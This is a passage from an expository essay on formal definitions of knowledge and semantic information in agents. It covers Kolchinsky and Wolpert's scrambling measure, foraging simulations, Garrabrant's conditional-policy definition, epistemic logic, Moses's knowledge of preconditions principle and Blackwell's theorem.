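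Hurricanes are a harder case, because they last only as long as energy flows through them from warm sea to cool air. But if we exchange hurricanes between different parts of the summertime Caribbean, they will be in much the same condition an hour later. A hurricane needs a certain kind of surroundings, but it doesn't need to be correlated with their details. The example only works for places that can sustain a hurricane, since one moved over dry land would soon fade. By contrast, if we put each food-caching bird in another bird's forest, it will look for its stores in the wrong places and be more likely to die over the next year. The results of these thought experiments also depend on the timescale, since ten minutes after the exchange the birds would be doing as well as ever.

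### Scrambling only part of the correlation

Full scrambling measures the total value of the correlations to a system, but doesn't identify which of them matter. Kolchinsky and Wolpert imagine a system that has 1 bit of information about which of two places has food and shares another 1,000 bits with features of the environment that make no difference to it. We would like a method that identifies the 1 bit about food.

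Their method is *coarse-graining*. A function φ sorts the possible environments into groups, and the intervention keeps the system's information about which group it is in while destroying its information about which member of the group. The probability of system state x in environment y becomes

p̂(x | y) = p(x | φ(y))

This is the average of the original probabilities over all the environments in y's group. If each environment has its own group, nothing changes, and if they all share one group, the scrambling is complete. In between, the remaining mutual information is I(X; φ(Y)).

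Each grouping leaves a certain amount of information and leads to a certain viability. The *information/viability curve* plots the best viability that any grouping achieves for each amount of information left. The *optimal intervention* is the grouping that leaves the least information while keeping viability unchanged. The information it leaves is the *amount of semantic information*. Dividing this by the original mutual information gives the *semantic efficiency*, a number between 0 and 1. The system with 1,001 bits of mutual information has 1 bit of semantic information and an efficiency of about 0.001.

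The optimal intervention also gives each state of the system a meaning. The *semantic content* of state x is the probability of each environment given x, after the intervention has removed all irrelevant correlations. For the bird, this is the probability of each hiding place given the state of its brain. A state may have more than one meaning. If a system knows about two equally good sources of food but has time to visit only one, knowing about either is enough, so there are two optimal interventions, which give the system's states different semantic contents.

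### The food-seeking agent

In a small computer model by Kolchinsky and Wolpert, food is in one of five places in a row, with equal probability for each. An agent starts in place 3, the middle one, with the food's exact location in memory as its target. At every step it moves towards its target, and it eats if it comes within one place of the food. An agent that has not eaten dies at the fifth step, when Kolchinsky and Wolpert measure viability.

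The agent's memory and the food's location share log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits. But if the food is in place 2, 3 or 4, the agent can eat it without moving, so it gains nothing from knowing which of the three it is. It has to move only when the food is at one of the ends, and then it must go the right way. The optimal grouping is therefore {1}, {2, 3, 4} and {5}. If place 1 joined the middle group, an agent with food in place 1 might have place 3 or 4 as its target and starve. Because the target originally matched the location exactly, the information left is simply the uncertainty about the group:

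2 × (1/5 × log₂ 5) + 3/5 × log₂(5/3) ≈ 0.929 + 0.442 = 1.371 bits

The efficiency is 1.371/2.322, or about 0.6. A target of 1 still means that the food is in place 1, but a target of 2 now means only that the food is somewhere in the middle three places.

The value of the information comes to about 22.1 bits, but this figure depends on how much entropy the model assigns to death. After full scrambling, an agent starves when the food is at one end and its target is not on that side of the middle. This happens with probability 2/5 × 3/5, or 24 per cent, ignoring a small chance that the food spoils. The model assigns death 100 bits of entropy of its own, because there are many more ways of being dead than alive, and 24 per cent of 100 bits is close to the published figure. If death had counted for 50 bits, the value would have been roughly half as large, but the 1.37 bits would not have changed.

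The 1.37 bits depend on a different choice, that of scrambling by grouping environments. Suppose we measure viability by survival alone and allow any change to the probabilities that keeps each target and each food location as common as before. We can then make the target 1 or 2 at random when the food is in place 1, and 4 or 5 at random when it is in place 5. When the food is in one of the middle places, the target can be anything, with odds that keep all five targets equally common overall. Every agent still eats, but its target now shares only 0.57 bits with the food's location. Kolchinsky and Wolpert don't claim that there is a single best way to intervene. The amount of semantic information is the least correlation that preserves viability among the interventions we allow.

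### How scrambling is related to kidnapping

The first version of the scrambled model, in which 24 per cent of agents starve, resembles a kidnapping test, and the two are the same when viability is an expected score, such as the probability of survival. In the notation of the kidnapping loss, the actual viability is then E[U(x(e), e)], where x(e) is the internal state that an agent forms in environment e.

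Full scrambling pairs state x with environment e with probability p(x)p(e). But p(x) is itself an average over environments:

p(x) = Σ p(e′) p(x | e′)

So we can produce the scrambled pairs by choosing an environment e′ at random, letting the agent form its internal state there, and then putting it in an environment e that we have chosen independently. That is a kidnapping. The value of information is

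ΔV = E[U(x(e), e)] − E[U(x(e′), e)]

which is the kidnapping loss, with the one difference that e′ may happen to be the same as e. With n equally likely environments this happens one time in n, so ΔV is (1 − 1/n) times the loss for moves to a different environment. For the satellite tracker, with ten possible positions, 0.9 × 0.889 gives the 0.8 found earlier. For the food-seeking agent ΔV is 0.24, and the loss for moves to a different environment is 0.24/0.8 = 0.30.

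Partial scrambling corresponds to moving the agent only between environments in the same group. We could move the food-seeking agent freely among the worlds with food in places 2, 3 and 4, and it would never go hungry.

The two operations can have different effects when the agent has altered its surroundings. Scrambling gives each bird a forest where another bird has hidden food, but a bird physically carried to another forest might find no stores there. It would then lose both the food and the use of its memory of where the food was. Flint's wording doesn't separate these losses, so scrambling is the cleaner test here.

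The identity also fails when viability is negative entropy. Suppose food is equally likely to be at A or B, and an agent knows where it is, goes there and eats. Across both cases, the agent ends up fed at A or fed at B, so its entropy is 1 bit. After full scrambling, it is equally likely to end up fed at A, hungry at A, fed at B or hungry at B, so its entropy is 2 bits and the information was worth 1 bit. Now kidnap a single agent from a world with food at A to one with food at B. It is certain to go to A and end up hungry, so its entropy is zero, the same as for an agent that was not moved. The loss is therefore zero for every move. The identity fails because entropy depends on how the cases differ from one another, so unlike an expected score, it can't be calculated for each case and then averaged.

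### Information that does harm

The value of information, like the kidnapping loss, can be negative. Kolchinsky and Wolpert give the example of a mutant bacterium that senses the direction of food and swims the other way. In a version of their model where the agent moves away from its target, the agent's information had a value of −13.7 bits. They consider it a strength of the theory that it allows information to be mistaken in this way.

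But the amount of semantic information was 1.37 bits for this agent too. The amount is meant to include every bit that affects viability, whether it helps or harms, so it can't show whether the agent is using its information well. It can also miss bits that matter. Suppose a bird knows where its food is but is wrong about where the hawks' territory is, and the benefit and harm are equal. Full scrambling then leaves its viability unchanged, so the optimal intervention keeps no information. By the definition, the bird has no semantic information, although both beliefs affect its viability.

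Two controllers can carry the same amount of information and perform very differently. In *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* (October 2026), LuValle, Uthamacumaran and Zenil consider a controller that has to match a coin toss. It senses the coin with an error rate of 10 per cent, passes the reading on internally with 5 per cent errors, and acts with another 10 per cent. A second controller is the same except that it reverses its action. In both, the three links carry 0.531, 0.714 and 0.531 bits, as measured by intervening on each link. Over 100,000 trials, the first controller succeeded 78.8 per cent of the time and the second 21.2 per cent. A third, which ignored its memory, succeeded about half the time.

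LuValle and colleagues conclude that no function of such an information profile can determine whether a controller works without an independent standard of success. The value of information includes such a standard, the viability function. Scrambling the memory brings both controllers' success rates to 50 per cent, so if we use task success as the viability function, the value is +0.288 for the first controller and −0.288 for the second.

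### Stored and observed information

Everything so far concerns correlation that exists at time 0, which Kolchinsky and Wolpert call *stored* semantic information. A system can also pick up information between time 0 and time τ. To measure this they use *transfer entropy*:

T(Y_t → X_{t+1}) = I(Y_t; X_{t+1} | X_t)

Transfer entropy is the number of bits we learn about the system's next state from the environment's present state, once we already know the system's present state. Suppose the lamp robot's memory cell is blank at first and then takes a reading that is right nine times in ten. The transfer entropy at that step is 0.531 bits. If the cell then keeps its reading, it still shares 0.531 bits with the lamp, but the transfer entropy at the next step is zero because the cell has received no new information.

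To find the *observed* semantic information, they keep the starting distribution and scramble how the system responds to the environment. At each step the system can respond only to the group φ(y) that the environment is in, while the environment still responds to the system as before. Suppose a system measures on its first step whether food is at A or B. Under full scrambling, the measurement gives A or B at random, so the system goes to the right place only half the time. The optimal intervention and the efficiency are defined as for stored information, with transfer entropy in place of mutual information.

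A bird looking for food it hid last autumn depends on stored information, and a bacterium following a chemical trail depends mostly on observed information. This distinction also describes the go-kart that bumps its way round the course better than its kidnapping loss does, which is zero. The go-kart would soon get stuck if its corrections no longer depended on where it had felt the wall, so it does depend on information about the course. A test of memory alone will miss this dependence, whether it counts as knowledge or only perception.

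Transfer entropy measures prediction, and LuValle and colleagues warn that prediction and causal effect are not generally interchangeable. Transfer entropy calculated only from recorded data may therefore not show a causal effect. The full theory tests for one by scrambling the correlations between the system and its surroundings.

### What a bit costs

At temperature T, setting up one bit of correlation between a system and its environment takes at least k_BT ln 2 of work, where k_B is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Kolchinsky and Wolpert compare this with the energy one bit can gain a system when a hamburger containing a million joules is in one of two places and there is time to visit only one. Without the bit, the system misses the hamburger half the time and so loses 500,000 joules on average. At the minimum work per bit, that energy could set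 up more than 10²⁶ bits of correlation.

The *thermodynamic multiplier* is the value of the information divided by the mutual information. For the food-seeking agent this is 22.1/2.32 ≈ 9.5, so the information is worth about 9.5 times the minimum energy needed to acquire it. This figure depends on the assumption that death has 100 bits of entropy. Irrelevant correlations lower the multiplier because they increase the mutual information without adding value. In the earlier example, only one of the system's 1,001 bits helps it find food, so the value of that bit is divided by 1,001.

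Two later works take up the thermodynamic side of the theory. *Information Thermodynamics of Agents* (2025) treats an agent's information processing as a physical change in its memory and examines the energy limits that follow. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) cites a result by Still and colleagues that memory wastes energy if it doesn't improve prediction. It then turns to semantic information for a way to tell which of the distinctions a system has learned are relevant, which thermodynamics doesn't provide.

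The minimum energy required may have little to do with how much an animal uses. Kolchinsky and Wolpert say that the real amount could be higher, and that the environment or an experimenter might supply it. They also leave out any energy that the system and environment exchange by interacting, and they are unsure whether this is always justified. None of this could plausibly change the answer in the hamburger example, but it might for a cell, where the margins are smaller.

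### A forager with a noisy sensor

Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents*, applied the theory to a simulated forager that is closer to an animal than the food-seeking agent, which has five possible worlds. The forager moves at constant speed across a square field with about 1,000 items of food, which appear at random and decay. It burns fuel constantly and dies when it runs out. It can sense food up to 4 units away and collect it from within 1 unit. When it senses food, it turns towards it and keeps going until it has collected an item.

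Viability here is the forager's expected lifetime. The researchers scrambled the forager's information by adding noise to its sense of direction. A noise level η means its heading is off by a random angle, spread evenly over a fraction η of the full circle. The transfer entropy when it detects food is log₂(1/η) bits. A forager with η = 1 heads in a completely random direction and gets no information, and each halving of the spread adds 1 bit. The researchers simulated 10,000 foragers at each of 200 noise levels, each starting with half a tank.

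A moderate amount of noise made almost no difference. Expected lifetime stayed on a plateau until the noise reached a certain level and then fell steeply. The location of this *semantic threshold* follows from the forager's shape. If the food is at the edge of its range, a forager that sets off in slightly the wrong direction will still pass close enough to collect it, as long as the largest possible error πη satisfies

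sin(πη) ≤ 1/4

The fraction on the right is the collecting distance divided by the sensing distance. At this ratio, the forager can be off by about 14.5 degrees to either side, so η ≈ 0.08 and the threshold is about 3.64 bits per detection. With more noise than that, the forager sometimes misses.

Sowinski and colleagues also introduced *viability per bit*, the slope of the curve that plots lifetime against transfer entropy. The slope is small for very noisy sensors, peaks just short of the threshold, and falls again beyond it, where further precision adds little to the forager's lifetime. A forager with no sense of direction still runs into some food by accident. Their formula gives it an expected lifetime of 0.83 full tanks at the main speed they simulated, compared with 0.5 if it never ate.

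The threshold stayed in the same place when they used the median lifetime instead of the mean, changed the forager's speed, or gave it other ways of searching, such as a random walk. This is good evidence that the threshold doesn't depend on details of the model. The result is less surprising given that all of these foragers behave the same way once they have locked on to a target, and the threshold depends only on the geometry at that moment.

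The 3.64 bits are also not quite the amount of semantic information in the 2018 sense. The researchers used a single kind of noise and didn't search for the best possible grouping. They also tracked only the forager's heading and the closest item of food, because the full set of states would have been too large to handle. The plateau isn't perfectly flat either. A forager that sets off at a slight angle travels a little further to its food, and the researchers' lower bound on viability implies a loss of up to about 4 per cent at the threshold. The definition requires exactly unchanged viability, for which the forager would need a perfect sensor and therefore infinitely many bits. In practice, somebody has to decide how much loss to ignore.

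### Uses since then

In a review in *Physics of Life*, Bartlett, Eckford and colleagues (2025) call the method a kind of "information knockout", comparing it to experiments in which geneticists disable a gene and see whether the organism still grows. Scrambling can likewise show that a correlation matters before anyone knows the mechanism behind it. Bartlett and colleagues also count the functional information in a genome as an important example of semantic information. This extends the theory naturally, but it shows how widely "the system" can apply, since a genome can suit its surroundings without anything we would ordinarily call learning.

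Scrambling the correlations is often the hard part of applying the theory. In *Exo-Daisy World*, Sowinski, Ghoshal and Frank (2024) applied it to a model planet on which black and white daisies regulate the temperature by absorbing or reflecting light from an unsteady star. They treated the daisies as the agent and measured viability by the share of the habitable area that the daisies cover. They studied how the daisies correlate with their planet but didn't scramble those correlations, because running every possible intervention is computationally infeasible for all but the smallest systems. Bartlett and colleagues list the daisy model among those in which researchers have found semantic thresholds, but by the theory's own standard, correlations can't establish such a threshold without an intervention.

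*On Drug Delivery System Parameter Optimisation via Semantic Information Theory* (2025) uses channel capacity, the most information a channel could carry, in place of the mutual information actually present, and finds that the result depends strictly on when one measures. It also describes semantic information as what a system needs to achieve its goal or maintain its existence, so this definition again refers to a task.

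*What does it mean for a system to compute?* (2025) extends the idea from information to computation. An agent starts with some information in memory, works out what to do, and then acts. The *value of computation* depends on how much the second step adds to the agent's later viability. By this measure, an agent can gain from thinking about data it already has, because thinking can make its information about the world more useful even though it can't increase the amount.

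The theory also faces conceptual doubts. *Chemical Systems for Wetware Artificial Life*, a review of research on synthetic cells, points out that describing a cell as "feeding" on information implies that information is a thing. The mathematics doesn't need this assumption. Scrambling changes the correlations between two systems without removing anything from either, whereas taking away a cell's food removes something from its surroundings. *The Natural Philosophy of Economic Information* notes that the theory deliberately leaves out evolutionary history, and tries to restore it. Philosophers who explain meaning by what natural selection favoured would also want that history included.

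### Does viability belong to the system?

Kolchinsky and Wolpert object to theories that begin with a goal chosen from outside the system. They argue that information serving such a goal has meaning for the scientist who assigned the goal, not for the system. Viability is meant to avoid this problem, and some later papers state that it does. Sowinski and colleagues describe the viability of their forager as "endogenously defined", meaning it comes from within the system. In their January 2025 preprint, Bartlett and colleagues wrote that viability is not an externally imposed utility function. In the version published that September, they wrote that it is "usually not" one.

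The 2018 paper is more cautious than either. It states that the viability function is "exogenously determined by the scientist analyzing the system", and gives three reasons for using viability. First, a viability function applies to every physical system, from a rock to a galaxy, while a utility function usually fits one situation. Second, a system must continue to exist to achieve almost any other goal. Third, it may be possible in principle to derive viability from the dynamics of the system and its environment, for example from the states they tend to settle into.

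None of these defences quite shows that viability is the system's own goal. Mass is also defined for every physical system, but that doesn't make it a goal of those systems. The third defence is a proposal for future work. The second is the most persuasive, but a precondition for a goal isn't the goal itself. A worker honeybee that correctly recognises a threat to the hive and stings a mammal usually dies. The information then has negative viability value for the bee, which this theory treats as the mark of a mistake, although the bee has made none. The value becomes positive if we take the colony as the system. Where to draw the boundary is a problem for any such theory, and in this case it determines whether the theory counts the bee as mistaken.

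Negative entropy has another problem. A human and a rhinoceros both have low entropy, so a process that reliably turned humans into rhinoceroses would count as preserving them. Kolchinsky and Wolpert mention this case and say that whether it is a drawback depends on what one means by self-maintenance, but it seems to be one for a theory of what information means to a particular system. Low entropy also doesn't guarantee life, since negative entropy would be at its maximum if starvation left every agent in exactly the same frozen state.

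The alternatives also have problems. One could define viability as the probability that the system is still in one of its living states, which is probably what most people have in mind. But this requires a list of those states, and nobody can write one for *E. coli*. One could instead measure how far the system is from thermal equilibrium, which gives the work one could extract by letting it reach equilibrium. This distance may be undefined for a system that exchanges energy with both something hot and something cold, such as a layer of fluid that forms regular currents when heated from below. In practice, researchers have made a sensible choice to suit each model: entropy for the agent with five places, lifetime for the forager and area for the daisies.

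Viability also leaves out much knowledge. The satellite tracker's guess doesn't affect whether the tracker continues to exist, so by this measure it has no semantic information about the satellite, even just before it transmits. Viability also excludes most of what astronomers know, for the same reason. If we replace viability with the tracker's chance of reaching the satellite, its information becomes valuable, and the rest of the mathematics works as before. Scrambling is a good way to identify which correlations a score depends on, even when the score isn't survival.

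Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest that one might automatically identify the agents in a physical system by searching for the boundary, timescale and starting distribution that maximise semantic information. The scientist would no longer have to choose those three things, but would still need a viability function before searching, unless they compared systems across every possible task and gave up on finding the single score that matters to those systems.

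## Knowledge as the choices an agent can make depend on a fact

Kidnapping and scrambling both compare scores, so someone must first supply a task or a viability function. Neither is needed if we consider what an agent could do, regardless of how well it does. In *Knowledge is Freedom* (2018), Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tentatively proposes that an agent knows a fact if it can make its choices depend on that fact in any way it likes. For example, a robot would know whether a lamp is on if it could press the switch only when the lamp is on, and could also press it only when the lamp is off.

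### Policies, facts and conditionals

Garrabrant starts with a set E of possible environments and a set A of actions. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for each environment, and P is the set of policies the agent could follow. P may leave out many policies, because an agent that can't tell two environments apart can't act differently in them.

A *fact* sorts the environments into groups, as coarse-graining does in Kolchinsky and Wolpert's theory. Write φ(e) for the group that environment e belongs to. To build a *conditional policy*, we choose one policy from P for each value of the fact, calling the choice for value f c(f), and then follow whichever one matches the actual value:

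p_c(e) = c(φ(e))(e)

A conditional policy works like an "if" statement in a program. The agent knows the fact if P is *closed* under conditionals, meaning that P already contains every conditional policy we can build from its members.

Garrabrant illustrates this with a fact that has four values and an agent that has four actions. Suppose a card shows a number from 1 to 4, and a robot moves twice, each time left or right, so its actions are LL, LR, RL and RR. With four numbers and four actions, there are 4⁴ = 256 possible policies. If the robot can't see the card, it has only the four that ignore the number.

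Now suppose the robot sees only whether the number is odd or even. It can choose one action for 1 and 3 and one for 2 and 4, which gives it 4 × 4 = 16 policies. If we take any two of these and follow one when the number is odd and the other when it is even, the combined policy still gives 1 and 3 the same action, and 2 and 4 the same action, so it is one of the 16. The robot therefore knows the parity. But if we follow "always LL" when the number is 1 and "always RR" otherwise, the combined policy gives LL for 1 and RR for 3. It is not one of the 16, so the robot doesn't know the number.

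Garrabrant describes several other kinds of partial knowledge, and we can count the policies for each.

| What the robot can find out | Policies available |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 |
| The parity, before it moves | 16 |
| The number, but only if its first move is to the left | 18 |
| Either the parity or whether the number is above 2, but not both | 28 |
| The number, but only after its first move | 32 |
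| The number, before it moves | 256 |

A robot that learns the number after its first move must choose that move without knowing the number, but can choose its second move separately for each number. This gives 2 × 2⁴ = 32 policies. We can therefore describe an agent that learns over time as having a single fixed set of policies that reflects when it learns.

A commenter on Flint's post about the kidnapping test suggested a similar model for economic agents. In it, a medieval smith chooses an action for every possible composition of his iron. His ignorance constrains these choices, much as a limited budget would, because he has to treat two kinds of iron the same way if he can't distinguish them. A piece of paper whose symbols vary with the composition loosens the constraint if he can act on the symbols.

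### Agents with too few or too many options

An agent with only one available policy knows everything by Garrabrant's definition, because any conditional policy we build from that policy is the same policy. The machine that always aims at position 3 would know the satellite's position, radio frequency and owner. Garrabrant calls this consequence weird.

An agent can also lose knowledge by gaining options. In the table, the robot that can find out either the parity or the size of the number, but not both, has 28 policies, including all 16 available to the robot that knows the parity. Yet it doesn't know the parity. Suppose we want it to do LL when the number is even, and to follow the policy "LL if the number is at most 2, otherwise RR" when the number is odd. It can follow either policy on its own, but combining them this way means doing RR for 3 and LL for the other numbers, and for that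 it would have to find out both facts.

The same thing happens with a thermostat whose only policy is to heat the room when it is cold. With just this policy, it counts as knowing every fact, including whether the room is cold. If we add buttons for "always on" and "always off", it has three policies. We can combine these into a conditional policy of heating the room only when it is warm, but the thermostat has no such setting, so by the definition it no longer knows whether the room is cold. Similarly, a robot that sees the lamp perfectly and has all four policies for pressing the switch loses its knowledge of the lamp if it commits to never using one of them.

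A commenter proposed adding a second condition to closure to handle the agent with one action. For any two values of the fact, some available policy must give different actions in some environment with one value and some environment with the other. This excludes the position-3 machine, but it is too weak. Suppose a robot's only policy is to press a button when the door is open. It presses in an environment where the lamp is on and the door is open, and doesn't press in one where the lamp is off and the door is closed. The robot therefore meets both conditions for knowing about the lamp, although it responds only to the door.

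A better definition would require that the agent can take each of at least two actions in every environment. Closure then guarantees a policy that takes one action when the lamp is on and the other when it is off, regardless of anything else. Garrabrant makes the same assumption when he shows that an agent can't know its own action. The requirement may be too strict, because it excludes the plain thermostat, which responds reliably to the temperature.

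### What the agent "could" do

Garrabrant says that he is confused about the word "could", and defining it is the main difficulty for a physical account. A robot with a fixed program does one thing in each environment, so strictly speaking it has one policy. We therefore have to decide which changes to the robot count as choices. One natural option is to hold its sensors and memory fixed and vary the program that connects them to its motors. The robot whose memory cell controls the switch then has every policy that depends only on the cell. The robot with the loose wire has those policies too only if we count reattaching the wire as reprogramming the robot rather than repairing it.

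One reply in the comments treats the environments as the agent's own beliefs about what is possible, and suggests that an agent could do whatever its reasoning hasn't ruled out. That might work for an agent thinking about itself, but it doesn't help someone looking into Flint's shipping container, because they would have to find the agent's beliefs before they could find out what it knows.

Another commenter asked why anyone would define knowledge through decisions. Garrabrant thinks that a theory of choice has to come before a theory of belief, or at least alongside it. He argued that if magic worked only for people who believed in it, you should believe in it, and that you could reach that conclusion only by considering what the belief would do for you. A critic replied that no decision theory can be best in a world that rewards or punishes internal states directly. The critic accepted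 Garrabrant's other argument, that an agent has to choose what to think about. This is a good reason to expect choices to affect what an agent comes to know, but it doesn't establish that knowledge should be defined by choices.

### Observables

Garrabrant later built the idea into a broader theory with Herrmann and Lopez-Wild in *Cartesian Frames* (2021). A frame consists of a set of options for the agent, a set of options for the environment, and a function that gives the possible world resulting from each pair. It can be drawn as a table with a row for each of the agent's options. The theory assumes that the agent is free to choose a row, so it doesn't explain what "could" means either.

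In slides for a talk with the same title, Garrabrant (2020) calls a property S of the world *observable* if, for any two options a₀ and a₁, the agent has an option that gives the same result as a₀ whenever S holds and the same result as a₁ whenever it doesn't. This is closure under conditionals again, but for results instead of actions. A property is *controllable* if the agent has one option that makes it true in every environment and another that makes it false in every environment.

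The lamp shows how the two are connected. Suppose pressing the switch always reverses the lamp's state.

| Option | Lamp on at the start | Lamp off at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Never press | Stays on | Stays off |
| Always press | Goes off | Comes on |
| Press only if it is on | Goes off | Stays off |
| Press only if it is off | Stays on | Comes on |

A robot that can't see the lamp has only the first two options, and neither guarantees that the lamp will end up off. A robot with all four can observe the lamp's starting state, and the third option guarantees that the lamp will end up off. Being able to observe the starting state gives the robot control over the final state, and we can say this without specifying which final state is better.

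The final state itself isn't observable, though. In general, no property can be both observable and controllable if there is at least one possible environment. Suppose that in some environment one option makes a property S true and another makes it false. If S were observable, the agent would have an option with the same result as the second when S is true and the same result as the first when S is false. In that environment, this option would make S false if S were true and true if S were false, which is a contradiction.

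Garrabrant uses "observable" to mean something the agent's choices can depend on, not something the agent looks at. An agent with only one possible action can observe everything in this sense, so the oddity about such agents remains. At the other extreme, an agent that alone determines the entire world can observe only what is true in every world.

Whether a property is observable also depends on how much detail the possible worlds include. Suppose the robot needs a second to check the lamp before pressing. If the worlds include the exact time of the press, checking and then pressing doesn't give quite the same result as pressing at once, so the lamp's starting state isn't observable. If the worlds leave out the timing, the starting state is observable. The earlier debate about whether a rock contains knowledge also depended on the level of description, but of the rock rather than of everything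 the agent affects.

Another comment on Flint's post uses observables to define the knowledge in a chart. A parchment holds knowledge of a coastline for a navigator to the extent that she can make her steering depend on the coast by looking at the parchment instead of the coast. Ten thousand hours of video taken from ships might contain the same coastline, but she would have to watch it before she could steer by it, so for most of the voyage she would have fewer choices than with a chart. The definition correctly ranks the chart above the video because it specifies a particular reader with limited time.

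### What is true in every compatible world

Computer scientists who study networks of communicating machines have long used a definition that doesn't mention choices. Fagin, Halpern and colleagues (1995), in *Reasoning About Knowledge*, apply it to people and robots, and even to the wires in a computer. A *run* is a complete possible history of the system, and the analyst specifies the set of runs that could occur. An agent knows a fact at a certain moment if the fact is true at every moment of every possible run at which the agent has the same internal state. In symbols,

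K_i φ holds at (r, t) if φ holds at every (r′, t′) with r′_i(t′) = r_i(t)

where r_i(t) is the internal state of agent i at time t in run r. *Using Counterfactuals in Knowledge-Based Programming* treats this as the standard definition.

*Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action* (Moses, 2016) gives the example of a bedside lamp. When the lamp's switch is in the "off" position, it knows that the lamp isn't lit. When it is in the "on" position, it only knows that the lamp is lit if no possible run includes a burnt-out bulb or another fault. The analyst can therefore change what the switch knows by changing the list of possible runs, without changing the switch.

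This definition is close to Garrabrant's. Suppose a robot has at least two actions and could follow any policy that depends only on its internal state. Then it knows a fact in his sense exactly when, in every environment, its state determines the fact's value. If two environments with different values left the robot in the same state, it would have to act the same way in both, so it couldn't follow a policy that calls for different actions in each case. The main difference is that the computer scientists' definition applies to one moment at a time, so a machine can know something today and not know it tomorrow. Garrabrant handles such cases by giving the fact an extra value that means "can't tell".

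AI researchers reached a similar definition while debating how robots know things. In the 1980s, the prevailing view was that a machine knew a fact if it stored a sentence stating the fact or could derive one by logic. *Formal Theories Of Knowledge In AI and Robotics* (Rosenschein, 1985) contrasts this view with an analysis of how the machine's state relates to its environment's state over time. *The Synthesis of Digital Machines with Provable Epistemic Properties* (Rosenschein and Kaelbling, 1986) shows that a definition based on the correlation between these states can satisfy the usual logical laws of knowledge, such as the law that whatever an agent knows is true, even if the machine stores no sentences.

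The correlation must have no exceptions. If the robot's memory cell matches the lamp only nine times in ten, the robot has no knowledge of the lamp, because each reading also occurs in runs where it is wrong. If we counted runs with every physically conceivable malfunction as possible, very few agents would know anything.

The definition also allows passive objects to know a great deal. If a certain pattern of scattered atoms in Flint's rock could arise only when a particular city had its lights on, the rock would know about the lights. Moses points out that the knower doesn't have to compute what it knows. A machine that held both an intercepted message and the key to its cipher would know the message's contents, even if decoding it took longer than the age of the universe. Fagin and colleagues devote a chapter to this problem, which they call *logical omniscience*, and part of another to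 knowledge that an agent can work out with an algorithm.

### Acting only when a condition holds

Adding actions to the definition makes it more useful for separating agents from rocks. Under Moses's *knowledge of preconditions principle*, if a condition must hold whenever an agent takes a certain action, the agent must know that the condition holds when taking that action.

His example is a cash machine designed to pay only customers with enough money in their accounts. Alice has plenty, but when she asks for a modest sum, the machine has lost contact with the bank and refuses her. If it paid her in that state, it would also have to pay a customer with no money, because its internal state would be the same. The bank's rule is only about the customer's account, but a machine can follow it only if it knows about the account when it pays.

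Suppose the agent acts at some moment without knowing that the condition holds. By the definition of knowledge, there is another possible moment at which its internal state is the same and the condition is false. If the internal state alone determines whether the agent acts, the agent also acts at that moment. This contradicts the assumption that the condition holds whenever the agent acts.

Moses uses the term *conscious action* for an action that the internal state determines in this way. The term doesn't imply awareness, and he applies the principle to a jellyfish that never stings its own body. The cell that fires the sting must be able to distinguish the jellyfish's flesh from everything else. The principle doesn't apply directly to an agent that tosses a coin to decide whether to act, since with the same internal state it could act in one case and not in the other.

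What an agent needs in order to know something can be surprising. Moses imagines four computers in a line, each with a number, where the first has to print the largest. The first computer's number is 75, and it receives a message that the second has 100. It still doesn't know the largest number if the third might have 150. But if each computer passes on only the larger of its own number and the one it has received from further down the line, the first can conclude that 100 is the largest. If it can't rule out a fifth computer, it may not know the largest number even after seeing all four.

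A computer can also learn from not receiving a message. Suppose every message takes one tick of a clock, and each computer passes a number on only if it is larger than any it has already sent. If the first computer knows that no other is more than three steps away and has heard of nothing above 100 by the third tick, it knows that 100 is the largest. The only relevant change inside it may be the time on its clock, so we can't identify its knowledge by looking for a stored copy of the fact. *Null Messages, Information and Coordination* (2022) studies how machines learn in this way from messages that aren't sent.

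Moses's principle requires perfect reliability, but a weaker version allows some errors. Suppose that 99 per cent of the cash machine's payments go to customers with enough money. Each internal state in which the machine pays has an associated probability that the customer has enough, and the average of this probability over all payments must be 0.99. Some payments may be much riskier than others, but the machine can't achieve this record unless its internal states when it pays are, on average, very good evidence about customers' accounts.

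The principle starts from a rule that the agent obeys, so it again concerns success at a task. A machine that never pays anyone obeys the bank's rule and doesn't need to know anything about accounts. Its success would show that it could tell Alice from a customer without money only if we also required it to pay Alice.

### Comparing sources for every task at once

Since we keep having to refer to tasks, we could consider all of them together. One source of information would then be better than another if it were at least as useful for every possible task. Statisticians and economists have studied this comparison for more than seventy years. They call a source an *experiment* and describe it by the probability of each possible report in each state of the world.

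A *garbling* of a source is a degraded copy, made by taking each report from the source and replacing it according to fixed probabilities, without looking at the world again. Blackwell's theorem says that one source is at least as good as another for every decision problem exactly when the second is a garbling of the first. A decision problem can have any set of actions, any payoffs and any initial probabilities for the states. Sherman and Stein had shown this for sources with finitely many possible reports. Blackwell's *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953) gave a new proof and extended the result to sources with infinitely many.

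Suppose one memory cell matches the lamp 90 per cent of the time and another matches it 70 per cent of the time. If we flip a quarter of the first cell's readings at random, the new readings are right with probability

0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.70

So the 70 per cent cell is a garbling of the 90 per cent cell, which is therefore at least as good for every task. The 90 per cent cell is not a garbling of the 70 per cent cell, because altering the 70 per cent cell's readings cannot make them right more than 70 per cent of the time in both states of the lamp.

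One half of the theorem is easy to prove, because an agent with the better source can add the noise itself and then act as an agent with the worse source would, so it never has to do worse. For the other half, we write each source as a table of probabilities, with a row for each state and a column for each report. The garblings of source X form a convex set of tables, meaning that any mixture of two of them is also in the set. If source Y is not in the set, a flat surface separates it from the set, just as a straight line can separate a disc from a point outside it. We can use the numbers that define this surface as payoffs in a task with one action for each of Y's reports and all states equally likely. In that task, an agent with Y that takes the action matching each report scores higher than an agent with X can by any method.

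The theorem also extends Garrabrant's idea to cells that make errors. Suppose a robot presses the switch with one probability when its cell holds a 1 and another when it holds a 0. We can plot its policy as a point in a square, whose coordinates are the robot's chances of pressing when the lamp is on and when it is off. A robot that can't see the lamp can reach only the diagonal, where the two chances are equal, while a robot with a perfect view can reach the whole square. A cell that is correct 90 per cent of the time gives access to 80 per cent of the square's area, and a 70 per cent cell gives access to 40 per cent, all of it within the larger region. By Blackwell's theorem, one source is at least as good as another for every task exactly when its set of available policies contains the other's.

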